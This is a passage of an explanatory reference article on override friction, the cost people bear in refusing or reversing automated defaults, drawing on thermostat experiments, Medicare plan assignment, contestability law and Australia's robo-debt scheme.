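# Override friction in deployed AI systems and how to measure it

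## What it costs to override an automated default

Override friction is how hard it is for a person to refuse, reverse or contest what an automated system does by default. Suppose a home thermostat is programmed to heat a bedroom to 21 °C at six every morning, and the woman who sleeps there wants it cool. She can turn the temperature down in a few seconds, but whether the change lasts depends on which button she presses. According to Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?*, a temporary hold on a Honeywell thermostat lasts only until the next scheduled change, while a permanent hold keeps the new temperature indefinitely. If she doesn't know about the permanent hold, she will have to turn the heat down again the next morning. Some thermostats have no permanent hold, including several older Nest models listed in Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat*.

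Friction like this may determine which of a system's wrong settings people correct, whether the system controls heating, denies insurance claims or is an AI agent acting on a person's computer. "Override friction" has no established definition, but economists and legal scholars have studied much the same thing under other names, chiefly "sludge", "transaction costs" and "contestability". This report uses its own working terms, given below.

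| Term | Meaning | In the bedroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | What an automated system does, or leaves in force, unless a person acts | Heating to 21 °C at six |
| Override | Any act by which a person refuses, changes, stops or reverses a default, from pressing a button to filing an appeal | Turning the temperature down |
| Override friction | The whole cost to a person of making an override take effect and last | Pressing the buttons, and either finding the permanent hold or doing it again every day |
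| Misaligned default | A default that the person entitled to decide would reject if informed and if overriding were free | Heat she does not want |
| Sound default | A default that the same person would keep under those conditions | Heat she would keep once she learned that it prevents mould |
| Mistaken override | An override of a sound default | Turning that heat down because she has not heard about the mould |
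| Override rate | The share of all defaults that people override | Mornings on which she turns the heat down, out of all mornings |
| Correction rate | The share of misaligned defaults that people override and that stay overridden | Mornings on which she turns unwanted heat down and it stays down, out of all mornings of unwanted heat |

A default is misaligned if an informed person who faced no friction would override it. If the definition omitted these conditions, every default that people left alone would count as sound, and override friction would be harmless by definition.

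### What the cost consists of

Overriding a default takes time and knowledge. Most overrides require more than pressing a button, such as going through menus, filling out forms or making phone calls. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, separate the "mechanical" cost of opting out, the effort of selecting something else, from the cost of the information needed to choose well. For overdraft protection or the extra insurance on a rental car, opting out takes one click, but working out whether to click can take far longer.

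Some overrides cost money. Many electric utilities run demand response programmes, which reward customers for letting the utility adjust their thermostats at times of peak demand. Customers who override the adjustment lose the reward, as Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) note in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*. Other people can also make overriding harder. When Pathak and colleagues asked the residents of 20 homes why they had or had not changed things like thermostats, windows and clothing, 19 of the 220 answers mentioned somebody else, such as "Others in the household would complain". Appealing against a decision takes time, and people usually go without whatever the decision took away while they wait.

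The time spent on repeated overrides is easy to overlook because each one is so short. Ten seconds at the thermostat every morning comes to about an hour a year, whereas finding the permanent hold takes perhaps a minute, once. People do get more efficient at things they do often, a finding that *Sludge and transaction costs* (Shahab and Lades, 2021) takes from transaction-cost economics. A rare override, such as a once-in-a-lifetime appeal, therefore takes the most effort per attempt.

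Shahab and Lades sort costs of this kind into search, evaluation, implementation and psychological costs, the last including stress, stigma and loss of autonomy. They also insist that the cost a person experiences is what matters. The same extra form may be trivial for one applicant and a serious obstacle for another who is preoccupied with money. Override friction therefore varies between users of the same system, even if they all see the same screen.

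The person who bears the burden of overriding a default doesn't always use the system. The woman with the thermostat does, but a welfare claimant who receives an automatically generated debt notice has never touched the software and contests its output from outside. In other cases a professional uses the system on someone else's behalf, as when a doctor dismisses a drug alert for a patient. The doctor makes the effort, but the patient bears most of the consequences if the doctor decides the override isn't worth the effort.

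### Why silence is ambiguous

When 95% of users leave a setting alone, they may like it, but they may also not have noticed it, not know they can change it, or have looked into changing it and decided it was too much trouble. A designer can't easily tell these reasons apart from usage data alone, because the setting stays unchanged in every case.

*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studies low-income members of Medicare Part D, the US drug insurance programme for older people. The programme assigns each new low-income member a plan chosen at random from a set that costs them nothing. The plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover, and members can switch at the start of any month. Only 16% opted out of their assigned plan at first, and after five years 45% had ever made an active choice.

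Because the programme assigned plans at random, some people got plans that fit them poorly. If staying meant agreement, these people should have left in much larger numbers. Among existing members whom the programme moved to a new random plan, those in their worst-fitting plan were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose actively than those in their best-fitting one. Their use of drugs fell by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for people with better-fitting plans, so it is hard to conclude that they stayed because they were content.

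This pattern is also hard to explain by switching costs. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues calculated that switching costs would produce it only if about 3% of members faced no friction, 92% faced friction worth more than $1,040, and hardly anyone fell in between. They call this distribution implausible but cannot rule it out. They also followed the same people over several reassignments. If switching costs explained the pattern, about 4% of people would choose actively on some occasions and not on others, but 26.5% did. They conclude that whether people choose actively depends mostly on passing changes in attention or information, unrelated to how much is at stake.

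This study is the best evidence against the idea that override friction decides which wrong defaults survive, and it deserves weight because the stakes were real and the assignment was random. But it does not separate people who never noticed the plan from people who noticed it but did not know they could leave. Switching was also about equally hard for everyone in the programme, so the study cannot show what would have happened if it had been much harder or easier.

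In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. Two trained coders rated each study on three possible reasons for the effect: the default looks like a recommendation, it feels like something one already has, or it is easier to keep. The first two predicted larger effects, but ease did not. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into the result for ease, because experimenters had rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this; Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

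Overrides are also hard to interpret. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a work on managing energy use in buildings, models any departure from a thermostat's programme as an override and describes it as generally a sign of discomfort. Yet 47% of the answers that Pathak and colleagues collected gave at least one reason unrelated to temperature, such as routine or fresh air. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar raise another possibility, which they call uninformed opt-out. When opting out is easy and learning whether the default is suitable is hard, some people opt out without learning. They call such a default "slippery", and some of the people who opt out would have been better off keeping it. A high override rate can therefore include many mistaken overrides.

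### Four shares that multiply

A simple accounting keeps these explanations apart. It is this reference's own arrangement and comes from no source:

correction rate = share noticed × share of those who know they can override × share of those who find it worth the cost × share of overrides that last

Each share applies only to the cases left by the one before, so the shares multiply. Suppose 100 defaults are misaligned and people notice 80 of them. They know they can do something about nine tenths of those, or 72, and think it worth the trouble in half of those, or 36. Nine tenths of the resulting overrides last, which leaves about 32 (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.32). About two thirds of the misaligned defaults therefore stay in force, even though no single share looks alarming.

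Override friction most directly affects the share of people who find overriding worthwhile. It also affects how many know an override exists, since learning this takes effort, and how many overrides last, since people may have to repeat them. It has much less effect on whether people notice a misaligned default, so a designer who only reduces friction will correct few defaults if most go unnoticed. If overriding became so easy that everybody who knew about it found it worthwhile, the correction rate in the example would double, to 0.65. If people noticed only a tenth of the misaligned defaults and the other shares stayed the same, the correction rate would be 0.04, and the same improvement would raise it to 0.08. The Medicare results look more like this second case, where a better switching form would help few people and a warning about uncovered drugs might help many.

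The shares are unlikely to be independent in practice. People who have learned that complaints go nowhere may stop checking for errors, so friction can also lower the share of errors noticed. The formula is therefore useful for locating a problem, but not for predicting how a redesign will turn out.

### One hundred defaults at different levels of friction

The correction rate also leaves out how much each error matters. Suppose 100 misaligned defaults cause losses spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars. Suppose also that people notice every one of these defaults, know they can override it, and do so whenever the loss exceeds the friction, and that every override lasts.

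| Friction per override | Defaults corrected | Losses left standing | Effort spent | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | 90 | $5 | $90 | $95 |
| $5 | 50 | $125 | $250 | $375 |
| $10 | 0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |

At a friction of $1, people leave ten defaults alone, losing an average of $0.50 on each, and spend $90 worth of effort correcting the other 90. Nearly all of the remaining cost is therefore the effort of correction, even though a 90% correction rate looks excellent. At a friction of $5, they leave 50 defaults alone, losing an average of $2.50 on each, and spend $250 worth of effort correcting the other 50.

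For a friction of *f* dollars between 0 and 10, the total cost is 100*f* − 5*f*², which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The first dollar of friction adds 95 dollars to the total and the tenth adds only 5, because each extra dollar falls on everyone who still overrides, and by the end almost nobody does. Small frictions on common overrides are therefore more expensive than they look. Once overriding is already very hard, making it slightly harder produces little visible change, because the people it would have affected have already stopped overriding.

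All of this assumes that people notice their losses and weigh them. If they notice only a random half of the defaults, they correct 45 at a friction of $1. The effort costs $45, the small losses they knowingly leave alone cost $2.50, and the 50 unnoticed defaults cost $250, for a total of $297.50. Friction deters people only from fixing trivial errors when they notice every default, but patchy attention leaves them as likely to miss a serious error as a trivial one.

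The example also contains no sound defaults. If it included some, making overrides easier would also make it easier to override those defaults by mistake, which is one reason designers sometimes add friction on purpose.

### Nudges, sludge and the right to contest

The idea that a default is acceptable only if people can easily escape it goes back at least to *Nudge*, the 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option, and Thaler and Sunstein required that it be easy and inexpensive to avoid. In *Libertarian Paternalism and the "Yeah, Whatever" Heuristic*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein described many of their proposals as a kind of "one-click paternalism". He also observed that many people stick with a default even when changing it is extremely easy, partly from inertia and partly because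 they assume that someone sensible picked it. An easy exit therefore protects the freedom of people who want to leave a default, but it doesn't ensure that everyone with a reason to leave will do so.

Thaler's editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) describes sludge as the opposite of a nudge. Good design helps people choose better "as judged by themselves", he wrote, while sludge "just mucks things up". Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* (2020) defines sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions", such as paperwork that takes time or money or that people find humiliating, and urges firms and public bodies to catalogue theirs regularly. A later version of the text (Sunstein, 2025) also calls sludge a form of manipulation.

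Sunstein defines sludge as excessive. Shahab and Lades point out that the right amount of it is then always zero, which leaves nothing to investigate. They prefer to define sludge by the costs that people experience and to ask separately whether those costs bring benefits, such as security or protection against fraud. "Override friction" is neutral in the same way, since the term doesn't imply that the friction is excessive.

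Lawyers and computer scientists have studied overrides from the perspective of the person affected. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue that this right is of little use unless people know that they face an automated decision and that they may challenge it. Explaining how the system reached a result is also not enough, because the explanation doesn't show whether the result followed the rules. They propose that organisations write the applicable rules in a form a computer can check and keep records of each decision, so that a reviewer can re-examine a contested one. If that worked, it would shift some of the work of contesting a decision from the individual to the organisation.

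*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) sets out the steps in contesting an automated decision, based on an analysis of 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. A person has to know that a decision exists and that there is a way to contest it, get enough of an explanation to judge whether to try, and find a path to a reviewer. The review produces a new decision, and the person may have to start again. These steps are close to the parts of the breakdown above, but they involve lawyers and tribunals rather than buttons.

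Lyons and colleagues also describe Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, in which successful appeals overrode individual debts but left in place the rule that was generating thousands more. For four years, the government used an automated system that matched welfare payments to tax returns and raised debts against recipients. The government sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. Some recipients won at a tribunal, but the system kept running, and many people never contested their notices. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

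### The user's wishes and wider goals

A default can serve a larger purpose and still be wrong for the person living with it, and demand response is the clearest example. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) cites a pilot programme in Worcester, Massachusetts, that cut peak electricity loads by 27 to 31%, and warns that overrides make such programmes less effective. Pathak and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30% of households override when a utility controls the thermostat directly. Those overrides are failures for the utility, but some of the households may already have been saving energy by keeping the thermostat at the limit of what they could bear, and the utility's adjustment then pushed them well past it.

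Whether a default is misaligned therefore depends on who is entitled to decide. If a programme lets households override a setting and only withholds the reward when they do, the household decides. Overriding a setting that the household would reject even when informed then counts as a correction, regardless of its effect on the grid. If a hospital or a public authority has legitimately fixed a setting to protect other people, the occupant's dislike does not make the setting misaligned, though it still burdens the occupant. A default can also waste energy without being misaligned. A schedule that keeps an empty house warm all day may suit an owner who never looks at the bill, and making overrides easier will not save that energy.

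## Office and dormitory thermostats that return to their default

Building managers can save energy by lowering a thermostat's default setting while leaving occupants free to raise it. Researchers have tried this in an office building and in student dormitories. In the dormitories, the thermostats kept returning to the default, so students who disliked it had to override it repeatedly.

### One degree and two degrees at the OECD

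Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, ran the office experiment in a building of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). During the heating season, they randomly varied the default setting of the office thermostats and tracked the settings employees chose over six weeks. A 1 °C cut in the default lowered the chosen setting by 0.38 °C on average. The drop would have been 1 °C if every office had followed the default, and zero if everyone had restored the old temperature.

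Brown and colleagues attribute 65% of this effect, or about 0.25 °C, to employees' behaviour. The rest probably came from the equipment, since the thermostats capped the temperature employees could choose and the analysis had to correct for the cap. The evidence for the behavioural part is modest (p = 0.044). A result at least this strong would turn up about 4% of the time if behaviour made no difference.

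A 1 °C cut in the default also lowered the chosen settings more than a 2 °C cut did. If everyone either keeps the new default or returns to the old temperature, this can happen only if less than half as many people keep the 2 °C cut as keep the 1 °C cut. For example, if 60% of people keep a 1 °C cut, the average setting falls by 0.6 °C, so a 2 °C cut lowers the average by less only if fewer than 30% keep it.

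Sunstein and Reisch (2014), in *Automatically Green*, attribute the result to effort. They suggest that most employees did not care enough about one degree to change the setting, but that two degrees made many of them cold enough to do so. If so, the friction of using an office thermostat is equivalent to between one and two degrees of warmth for many employees. People also seem to respond faster to larger changes at home. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications* reports that occupants of 1,400 single-person homes reacted to changes of 8 °F within a median of 15 minutes and to changes of 2 °F within a median of 30 minutes.

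According to *Nudgeable, to a Degree* (Nelson-Poteet, 2025), Brown and colleagues suggested a less worrying explanation, which is that people may feel no difference within a certain range of temperatures. An employee who can't feel a one-degree cut has nothing to correct, so the default isn't misaligned and the friction does no harm. The chosen settings look the same under both explanations.

The default had less influence on employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment. Overriding it was probably easier for them, because they knew how the thermostat worked and were used to changing it. But they may also have had firmer views about temperature, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations because the habit of adjusting wasn't randomly assigned. Firm views alone can be enough to make a default ineffective. Sunstein and Reisch cite a study of environmental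 economists at a conference in which the default amount did not affect how much they paid to offset the carbon emissions of their flights, apparently because they thought they knew the right figure.

The working-paper version of *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* reports no evidence that people in shared offices behaved differently from those in single offices, so having colleagues in the room did not seem to make overriding the default harder.

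### Resets in Delaware dormitories

Nelson-Poteet's master's thesis at the University of Delaware changed how much work it took to keep an override in force, whereas the OECD experiment changed how much people had to gain from one. The thesis covered 566 rooms, most shared by two students, in five residence halls.

Each room's thermostat has a band of temperatures, normally 72 to 75 °F (22 to 24 °C). The system heats the room below the band and cools it above the band. Students can shift the band up or down by as much as 3 °F, so a setting of −3 means a band of 69 to 72 °F. University staff can make the same shift remotely. In October 2024 they did so at about six in the morning on selected days, replacing the students' settings. The university told residents about the study only afterwards.

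The experiment combined two default schedules with two reset frequencies. In the "abrupt" rooms, the default was −3 from the first week. In the "gradual" rooms, it was 0 in the first week and fell by one degree a week to −3 in the fourth. The thermostats in half the rooms of each kind returned to the default every weekday, and the other half only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Staff set the thermostats in the control rooms to 0 only once, a few days before the start.

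| Rooms | Average setting, week 1 (°F) | Average setting, week 4 (°F) | Manual adjustments per room over four weeks | Rooms at the default at least half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | −1.44 | −1.71 | 2.00 | 25.4% |
| Gradual, reset twice a week | −1.01 | −2.86 | 3.06 | 45.4% |
| Gradual, reset every weekday | −0.41 | −2.91 | 4.38 | 75.0% |
| Abrupt, reset twice a week | −2.83 | −2.91 | 2.25 | 82.3% |
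| Abrupt, reset every weekday | −2.86 | −2.84 | 3.84 | 94.5% |

In the control rooms, which had no resets, students turned their thermostats down to an average of about −1.7. This makes everything else in the table harder to interpret. A default of −3 was only a little cooler than most students wanted, while a default of 0 was too warm. In the first weeks of the gradual schedule, students turned the temperature down and staff turned it back up.

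This may be why the gradual schedule did no better than the abrupt one. *Raising the AC temperature in the tropics, one degree at a time* (Somasundaram, Koch and Lim, 2023) found that gradual changes worked better when the aim was to use less air conditioning. Nelson-Poteet suggests that going gradually may matter only for larger changes. His gradual schedule was also a poor test, since it started on the wrong side of what students preferred.

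### More overrides, less time away from the default

Rooms with weekday resets had more manual adjustments than rooms with twice-weekly resets (43% more on the gradual schedule and 71% more on the abrupt one), but they spent more of their time at the default. The share of rooms that never left the default was about the same at both frequencies (29% and 32% on the gradual schedule, and 64% for both on the abrupt one). The difference therefore came from students who did override, who made more adjustments but spent less of their time away from the default.

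A student who wants −1 in a room with a default of −3 would need one override in four weeks if her setting lasted, eight if it reset on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and twenty if it reset every weekday. Her preference is the same in all three cases, but a facilities manager who looked only at the number of overrides might think that she disliked the default far more in the last case, or that she found it very easy to change.

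A high override count can therefore be a sign of high friction. Friction before the first override, such as a hidden menu, lowers the count because some people never make one, while a default that keeps returning raises it, at least until people give up. In Delaware, some students evidently let the default stand. If they had reversed every reset, weekday resets would have produced two and a half times as many overrides as twice-weekly ones, but the actual ratios were 1.4 and 1.7. These ratios are only a rough guide, because rooms in the control group averaged two adjustments without any resets.

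The results are less informative about whether repeated effort keeps a *wrong* default in place. By week 4 the average settings in all four groups were within a tenth of a degree of each other, and Nelson-Poteet concludes that the frequency of resets had little effect on the settings. The default was at the bottom of the thermostat's range, and many students would have chosen something close to it anyway. Room temperatures also differed less than the settings did. In week 4 the treated rooms averaged about 71.6 °F and the control rooms about 72.1 °F, so most students in the treated rooms were tolerating a temperature about half a degree cooler.

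The two weeks after the resets ended are more informative, because a single override would now have lasted. Yet between 76% and 81% of the treated rooms stayed at −3 for the whole second week, while the control rooms still averaged −1.7. The effort of repeating an override can't explain this. Some students were presumably content with that setting. Others may have learned that their settings never held and stopped trying, since nobody had told them the resets were over.

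Nelson-Poteet assigned rooms to groups by cutting existing lists into consecutive blocks, rather than randomising room by room, because he considered the order of the lists already random. One group started out about 0.4 °F warmer than the other three treated groups, but his main estimates subtract such starting differences, which makes the assignment method less of a concern.

### The rooms where nobody touched the thermostat

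In 188 of the 566 rooms, nobody adjusted the thermostat during the four weeks. The other 378 averaged 4.7 adjustments each. A survey sent two weeks after the resets ended gives some idea of why residents in so many rooms made no adjustments, though only about a fifth of residents completed it.

Of the 235 students who did, 57 had not known how to change the temperature in their own room, and 170 had not known how to change it in the lounges and study rooms, where the thermostats worked the same way. Only 64 were confident that their own thermostat worked properly, and another 64 thought it didn't. Inspections of all the rooms found no evidence of a broken thermostat. A student in an earlier pilot had tried the thermostat once and reported that "it didn't work, so I never did so again".

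A working thermostat could easily give that impression. Suppose a room is at 71.5 °F and a student raises the setting from −3 to −1. The band moves from 69–72 °F to 71–74 °F, but the room is inside both bands, so neither the heating nor the cooling comes on and nothing seems to happen. If the student's setting has also been reset by the next morning, the thermostat looks broken. About 30% of respondents in the rooms with resets thought their thermostat was broken, against 21% in the control rooms, though with so few respondents the gap could easily be due to chance.

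A student who believes the thermostat is broken will never use it, despite having full control of it. In the formula for the correction rate, this is a failure to know that an override is possible, so making the buttons easier to press would not help. Nelson-Poteet acknowledges that this leaves the default's effect on residents' welfare unclear. He also warns building managers that teaching residents to use their thermostats could backfire by removing a barrier that had kept many of them at the default. That worry is reasonable for someone who wants to save energy, but withholding the teaching for that reason would mean relying on residents' mistakes.

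Effort also mattered. Four in five respondents said they would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier, for example through an app. Effort influenced whether 86 respondents adjusted it, by their own account, and 156 mentioned the comfort of a roommate or guest. Forgetting about the thermostat seems to have been less important, and a cold room is harder to overlook than the list of covered drugs in a Medicare plan. The survey reminded students of the thermostat and told them they could change the setting, but only 43 of the 156 rooms with a respondent recorded an adjustment between the survey and the end of data collection.

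### Complaints, savings and what residents would accept

Nelson-Poteet had run earlier pilots in spring 2024, in both cool and warm weather, but abandoned the warm-weather one after a week because so many students complained to the facilities department about the temperature of their rooms. Complaining takes more effort than pressing a button on the wall, but it was the only kind of override that could change the schedule itself. A student who adjusted the thermostat changed one room until the next reset. The complaints ended the schedule within days, unlike the individual appeals in the robo-debt scheme. The autumn results therefore come from conditions mild enough for students to tolerate.

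In February 2025 Nelson-Poteet also widened the band in some rooms, so that heating came on only below 69 °F, while cooling still came on only above 75 °F. Rooms with the wider band and no resets used 28% less energy than control rooms. Rooms with the wider band that also returned to the default once a week used 36% less. These figures are rough, because the treated rooms had been more than 1 °F cooler than the control rooms before the trial. If they are about right, most of the saving came from the better default rather than the weekly resets.

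He estimates that the weekly resets would save the university about $119 over a semester across all 566 rooms, or 21 cents a room. The university pays less than market rates for energy, so the saving would be larger elsewhere. Residents put a much higher price on the inconvenience. Of the 235 respondents, 141 said they would go through the autumn study again for $10, but 72 said they would refuse even $25. These answers are unreliable because the offers were hypothetical, and they reflect discomfort as well as effort, under a harsher schedule than the weekly one. Even so, a reset that saves 21 cents a room is worthwhile only if it causes residents very little trouble.

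### Choosing a temperature on paper

*Nudges for People Who Think*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto, describes an experiment in which participants chose a temperature for an imaginary thermostat after seeing a default between 14 and 32 °C. Their choices showed no systematic relation to the default. Participants said they had thought mainly about comfort and cost, and many suspected a trick, especially when the default was extreme. In a second experiment, giving a reason for the default barely changed the choices.

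This conflicts with the field experiments less than it seems to, partly because the changes differed in size. A default of 14 °C is much further from what most people want than a cut of one or two degrees, and the OECD employees had already begun to reject the larger cut. Overriding the default also took less effort here, because participants had to name a temperature either way, and naming 21 was no harder than naming 14. Nobody had to get up, find out how the thermostat worked or do it again the next morning. Sunstein and Reisch make a similar point about a light bulb experiment in which about 56% of participants rejected the inefficient bulb even when it was the default. They expect that fewer would have switched if switching had taken any real steps.

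If friction is much of what makes a thermostat default stick, removing it should remove most of the effect, and that is roughly what happened with the hypothetical question. But the question also made everyone pay attention to the temperature, so the result can't separate the effect of less friction from that of more attention. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025), which compares five field studies with imagined versions of the same choices, gives another reason not to read much into the size of the effect. Comparing real rooms that differ only in how long a thermostat override lasts would be more informative.

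## Smart thermostats in homes, and the day one utility locked them

Smart thermostats make overriding about as easy as it can be, since people can change the temperature from a phone. Researchers have run randomised studies of them in California and Ontario. The Californian households overrode their thermostats almost twice a day and saved no measurable energy. The Ontario households seldom overrode theirs during the expensive afternoon hours, and an automatic energy-saving feature sharply cut their use of air conditioning. Easy overrides don't always lead to frequent overrides, and comparing the two studies gives some idea of what else matters. In Colorado, a utility blocked overrides altogether for one hot afternoon.

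### California: overriding one's own schedule

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, recruited 1,385 households at Californian malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. They offered a random half a free, professionally installed smart thermostat, while the other half kept the thermostats they had. The new thermostat let users schedule temperatures for each day of the week and change them from a phone. Its design favoured saving energy. The thermostat compared a household's settings with those of similar homes, and when someone made a temporary change that used less energy, a prompt offered to make it permanent, so an override took less work to make permanent if it saved energy.

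Over 18 months, the thermostat lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically significant. Engineering models had predicted that homes like these would save 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Judging by the standard errors, the true effects could be up to about four percentage points above or below the estimates. The study therefore rules out the predicted gas saving but not the much smaller predicted electricity saving.

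Brandon and colleagues examined logs from 372 of the homes, mostly from the autumn of 2012, to find out what had gone wrong. Nearly all the households had programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. The average schedule set cooling at 78.8 °F (26 °C) and heating at 64 °F (18 °C), which uses less energy than the settings the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode the schedule 1.7 times a day on average, mostly to make the house warmer in cold weather or cooler in hot weather.

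These people were overriding a default they had chosen themselves. If a woman schedules 64 °F to keep her gas bill down and then turns the heat up on a cold evening, it isn't obvious which choice was the mistake. A small number of households planned their overrides. They scheduled a morning temperature of about 55 °F, which in effect switched the heating off, and turned it up by hand when they came home. They came home at a different time each day, so no fixed schedule would have worked for them.

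Brandon and colleagues conclude that the way people used the thermostat explains the missing savings. Their figures support this better for schedules than for overrides. Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. Households with more overrides than the median used no more gas than those with fewer. Only the tenth that overrode most, fewer than 40 homes, stood out, using about a third more gas than the control group. Brandon and colleagues point out that none of these comparisons is experimental. A family with a new baby might both override more and use more gas, whatever thermostat it had.

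A phone app also makes it easier to turn down the heating or cooling. On 18 days when the local utility asked its customers to save electricity, the new thermostat reduced electricity use by 4%. There was no such reduction when the state's grid operator issued alerts, so the result could be a fluke.

### Ontario: a feature that few people overrode

In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied 2,133 thermostats in Ontario households that had owned one for at least a year. Most Ontario households pay more for electricity at busy times of day. In August 2019 the manufacturer, Ecobee, invited 1,319 of the households, chosen at random, to turn on a software package called Eco+. One of its features raises the cooling setting by 1 to 4 °F on weekdays between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., when electricity is most expensive, and can cool the house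 a little beforehand. Users choose how strongly the feature acts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 is the default and 1 switches it off.

Households that used the feature ran their air conditioners for 7.3 fewer minutes in each peak hour. The comparison households ran theirs for only about 8.3 minutes an hour, so this was an 88% cut. It saved each household 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

Blonz and colleagues counted an override whenever someone turned the temperature down during the peak hours, unless a manual setting was already in force at 10 a.m. This happened on about 5% of summer days. The rate rose above 6% on days hotter than 80 °F (27 °C) and fell to 2.8% on days that stayed below 70 °F (21 °C). Of the 2,133 households, 1,649 overrode the feature at least once, so most people evidently knew how. Overriding also worked, since the feature had no detectable effect on the temperature setting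 while an override was in force.

The 5% figure is how often people overrode their ordinary schedules in the afternoon, before Ecobee sent out its invitations. They may have overridden the new feature more or less often.

Turning the feature on was harder than overriding it, and that difficulty probably prevented more energy savings than all the overrides did. About 80% of the invited households signed up for Eco+, but the price feature worked only if they also entered their electricity supplier and tariff. Only 367 households, a minority of those invited, ended up with it running. Blonz and colleagues think many people didn't have this information at hand and skipped the step or gave up. They estimate that if Ontario gave away 100,000 smart thermostats, raising the share with the feature running from 24% to 50% would roughly double the reduction in peak demand, from 8–11 megawatts to 17–23.

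### Why the two results differ

Some of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured.

| | California | Ontario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the default | The household | The household, with the software adjusting it at peak times |
| How electricity was priced | For most households, by total use | By time of day |
| What counted as an override | Any manual departure from the schedule, day or night | Turning the temperature down between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., if no manual setting was in force at 10 a.m. |
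| Override rate | 1.7 a day | About 5% of summer days |
| Energy measured | All the household's electricity and gas | Air conditioner running time |
| Result | No significant change | 88% less at peak times in homes using the feature |

The 5% figure understates how actively the Ontario households controlled their thermostats. Before the experiment, manual settings were in force about a third of the time. Someone who turned the temperature down at breakfast and left it there all afternoon had overridden the schedule, but Blonz and colleagues would not have counted it. We therefore can't conclude from the two override rates that Californians override more.

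The Ontario feature could save energy more easily because many of the homes were empty in the afternoon. Blonz and colleagues divided the households into thirds by how much movement the thermostats' sensors had detected at peak times in July. The feature cut air conditioning by about the same amount in all three groups, but only the people who were most often at home spent noticeably more time at temperatures they didn't like. In the other two groups, it mostly saved energy in empty rooms.

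The changes were also small. The feature raised the setting by an average of 1.7 °F (0.9 °C), and a house takes about three hours to become uncomfortably warm. Many employees in the OECD offices left this kind of change alone.

The prices probably affected the software more than the people. Few people think about 29 cents when they are hot, but a price that varies by the hour lets software save money by moving air conditioning to cheaper times. More than 90% of the Californian households were charged according to their total electricity use, so running the air conditioner earlier in the day would not have saved them anything.

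Finally, the 88% applies only to households that chose the feature and completed the setup. People who hated having software adjust their air conditioning could decline. Across all the invited households, including those that never used the feature, the cut was about a fifth. The Californians were volunteers too, but they had volunteered for a free thermostat, and nobody had asked them to accept warmer afternoons. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

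### The temperature wedge

Overrides alone can't show how well a default suits the people who leave it in place. Blonz and colleagues therefore built a measure of misfit that doesn't depend on anyone pressing a button. They call it the temperature wedge, and calculate it for each home and each hour:

1. They take the household's average setting for the same weekday and hour in July 2019, before the invitations, as its preferred temperature.
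2. Every five minutes, they take the difference between the actual indoor temperature and the preferred one, ignoring whether the room is too warm or too cool.
3. They average the twelve differences.
4. They keep this average if a sensor detected movement at any point in the hour, and otherwise set the wedge to zero.

Suppose a household kept its thermostat at 74 °F at three o'clock on Tuesdays in July. On a Tuesday in August, the house is at 75 °F for the first half of that hour and 76 °F for the second. The average wedge is 1.5 °F if somebody is at home and zero if nobody is. Blonz and colleagues also record the largest difference within the hour, here 2 °F, because an average can hide a short spell of discomfort. For example, an occupied house six degrees too warm for ten minutes, and at its usual temperature for the rest of the hour, has an average wedge of only one degree.

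The feature raised the average wedge at peak times by about 0.2 °F across all households that used it. For the households most often at home, the wedge grew by 0.5 °F between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and by as much as 1 °F in the late afternoon.

The wedge does seem to measure something that leads people to override. In data from the summer of 2018, it stayed low for hours, climbed steeply in the half hour or so before an override, and then slowly fell. Some of this climb comes from how the wedge is defined. It is zero until somebody moves, and people have to come home or walk up to a thermostat to override it, so movement jumps just before many overrides. But the indoor temperature was also rising in the hours before, and Blonz and colleagues found too little extra movement to account for all the overrides.

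However, past settings are an imperfect guide to what people want. If a household never changed the schedule that came with its thermostat, this method treats that schedule as its preference. A family happy to be a degree warmer in return for a lower bill also has a wedge of one degree, although nothing needs correcting. The wedge therefore measures how far a default departs from people's earlier settings, but not whether the default is misaligned.

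### Putting up with one degree

Blonz and colleagues argue that their results don't just reflect default bias, the tendency to leave a setting alone because it is already there. They reason that people sometimes did override, so overriding can't have been so difficult that nobody would bother.

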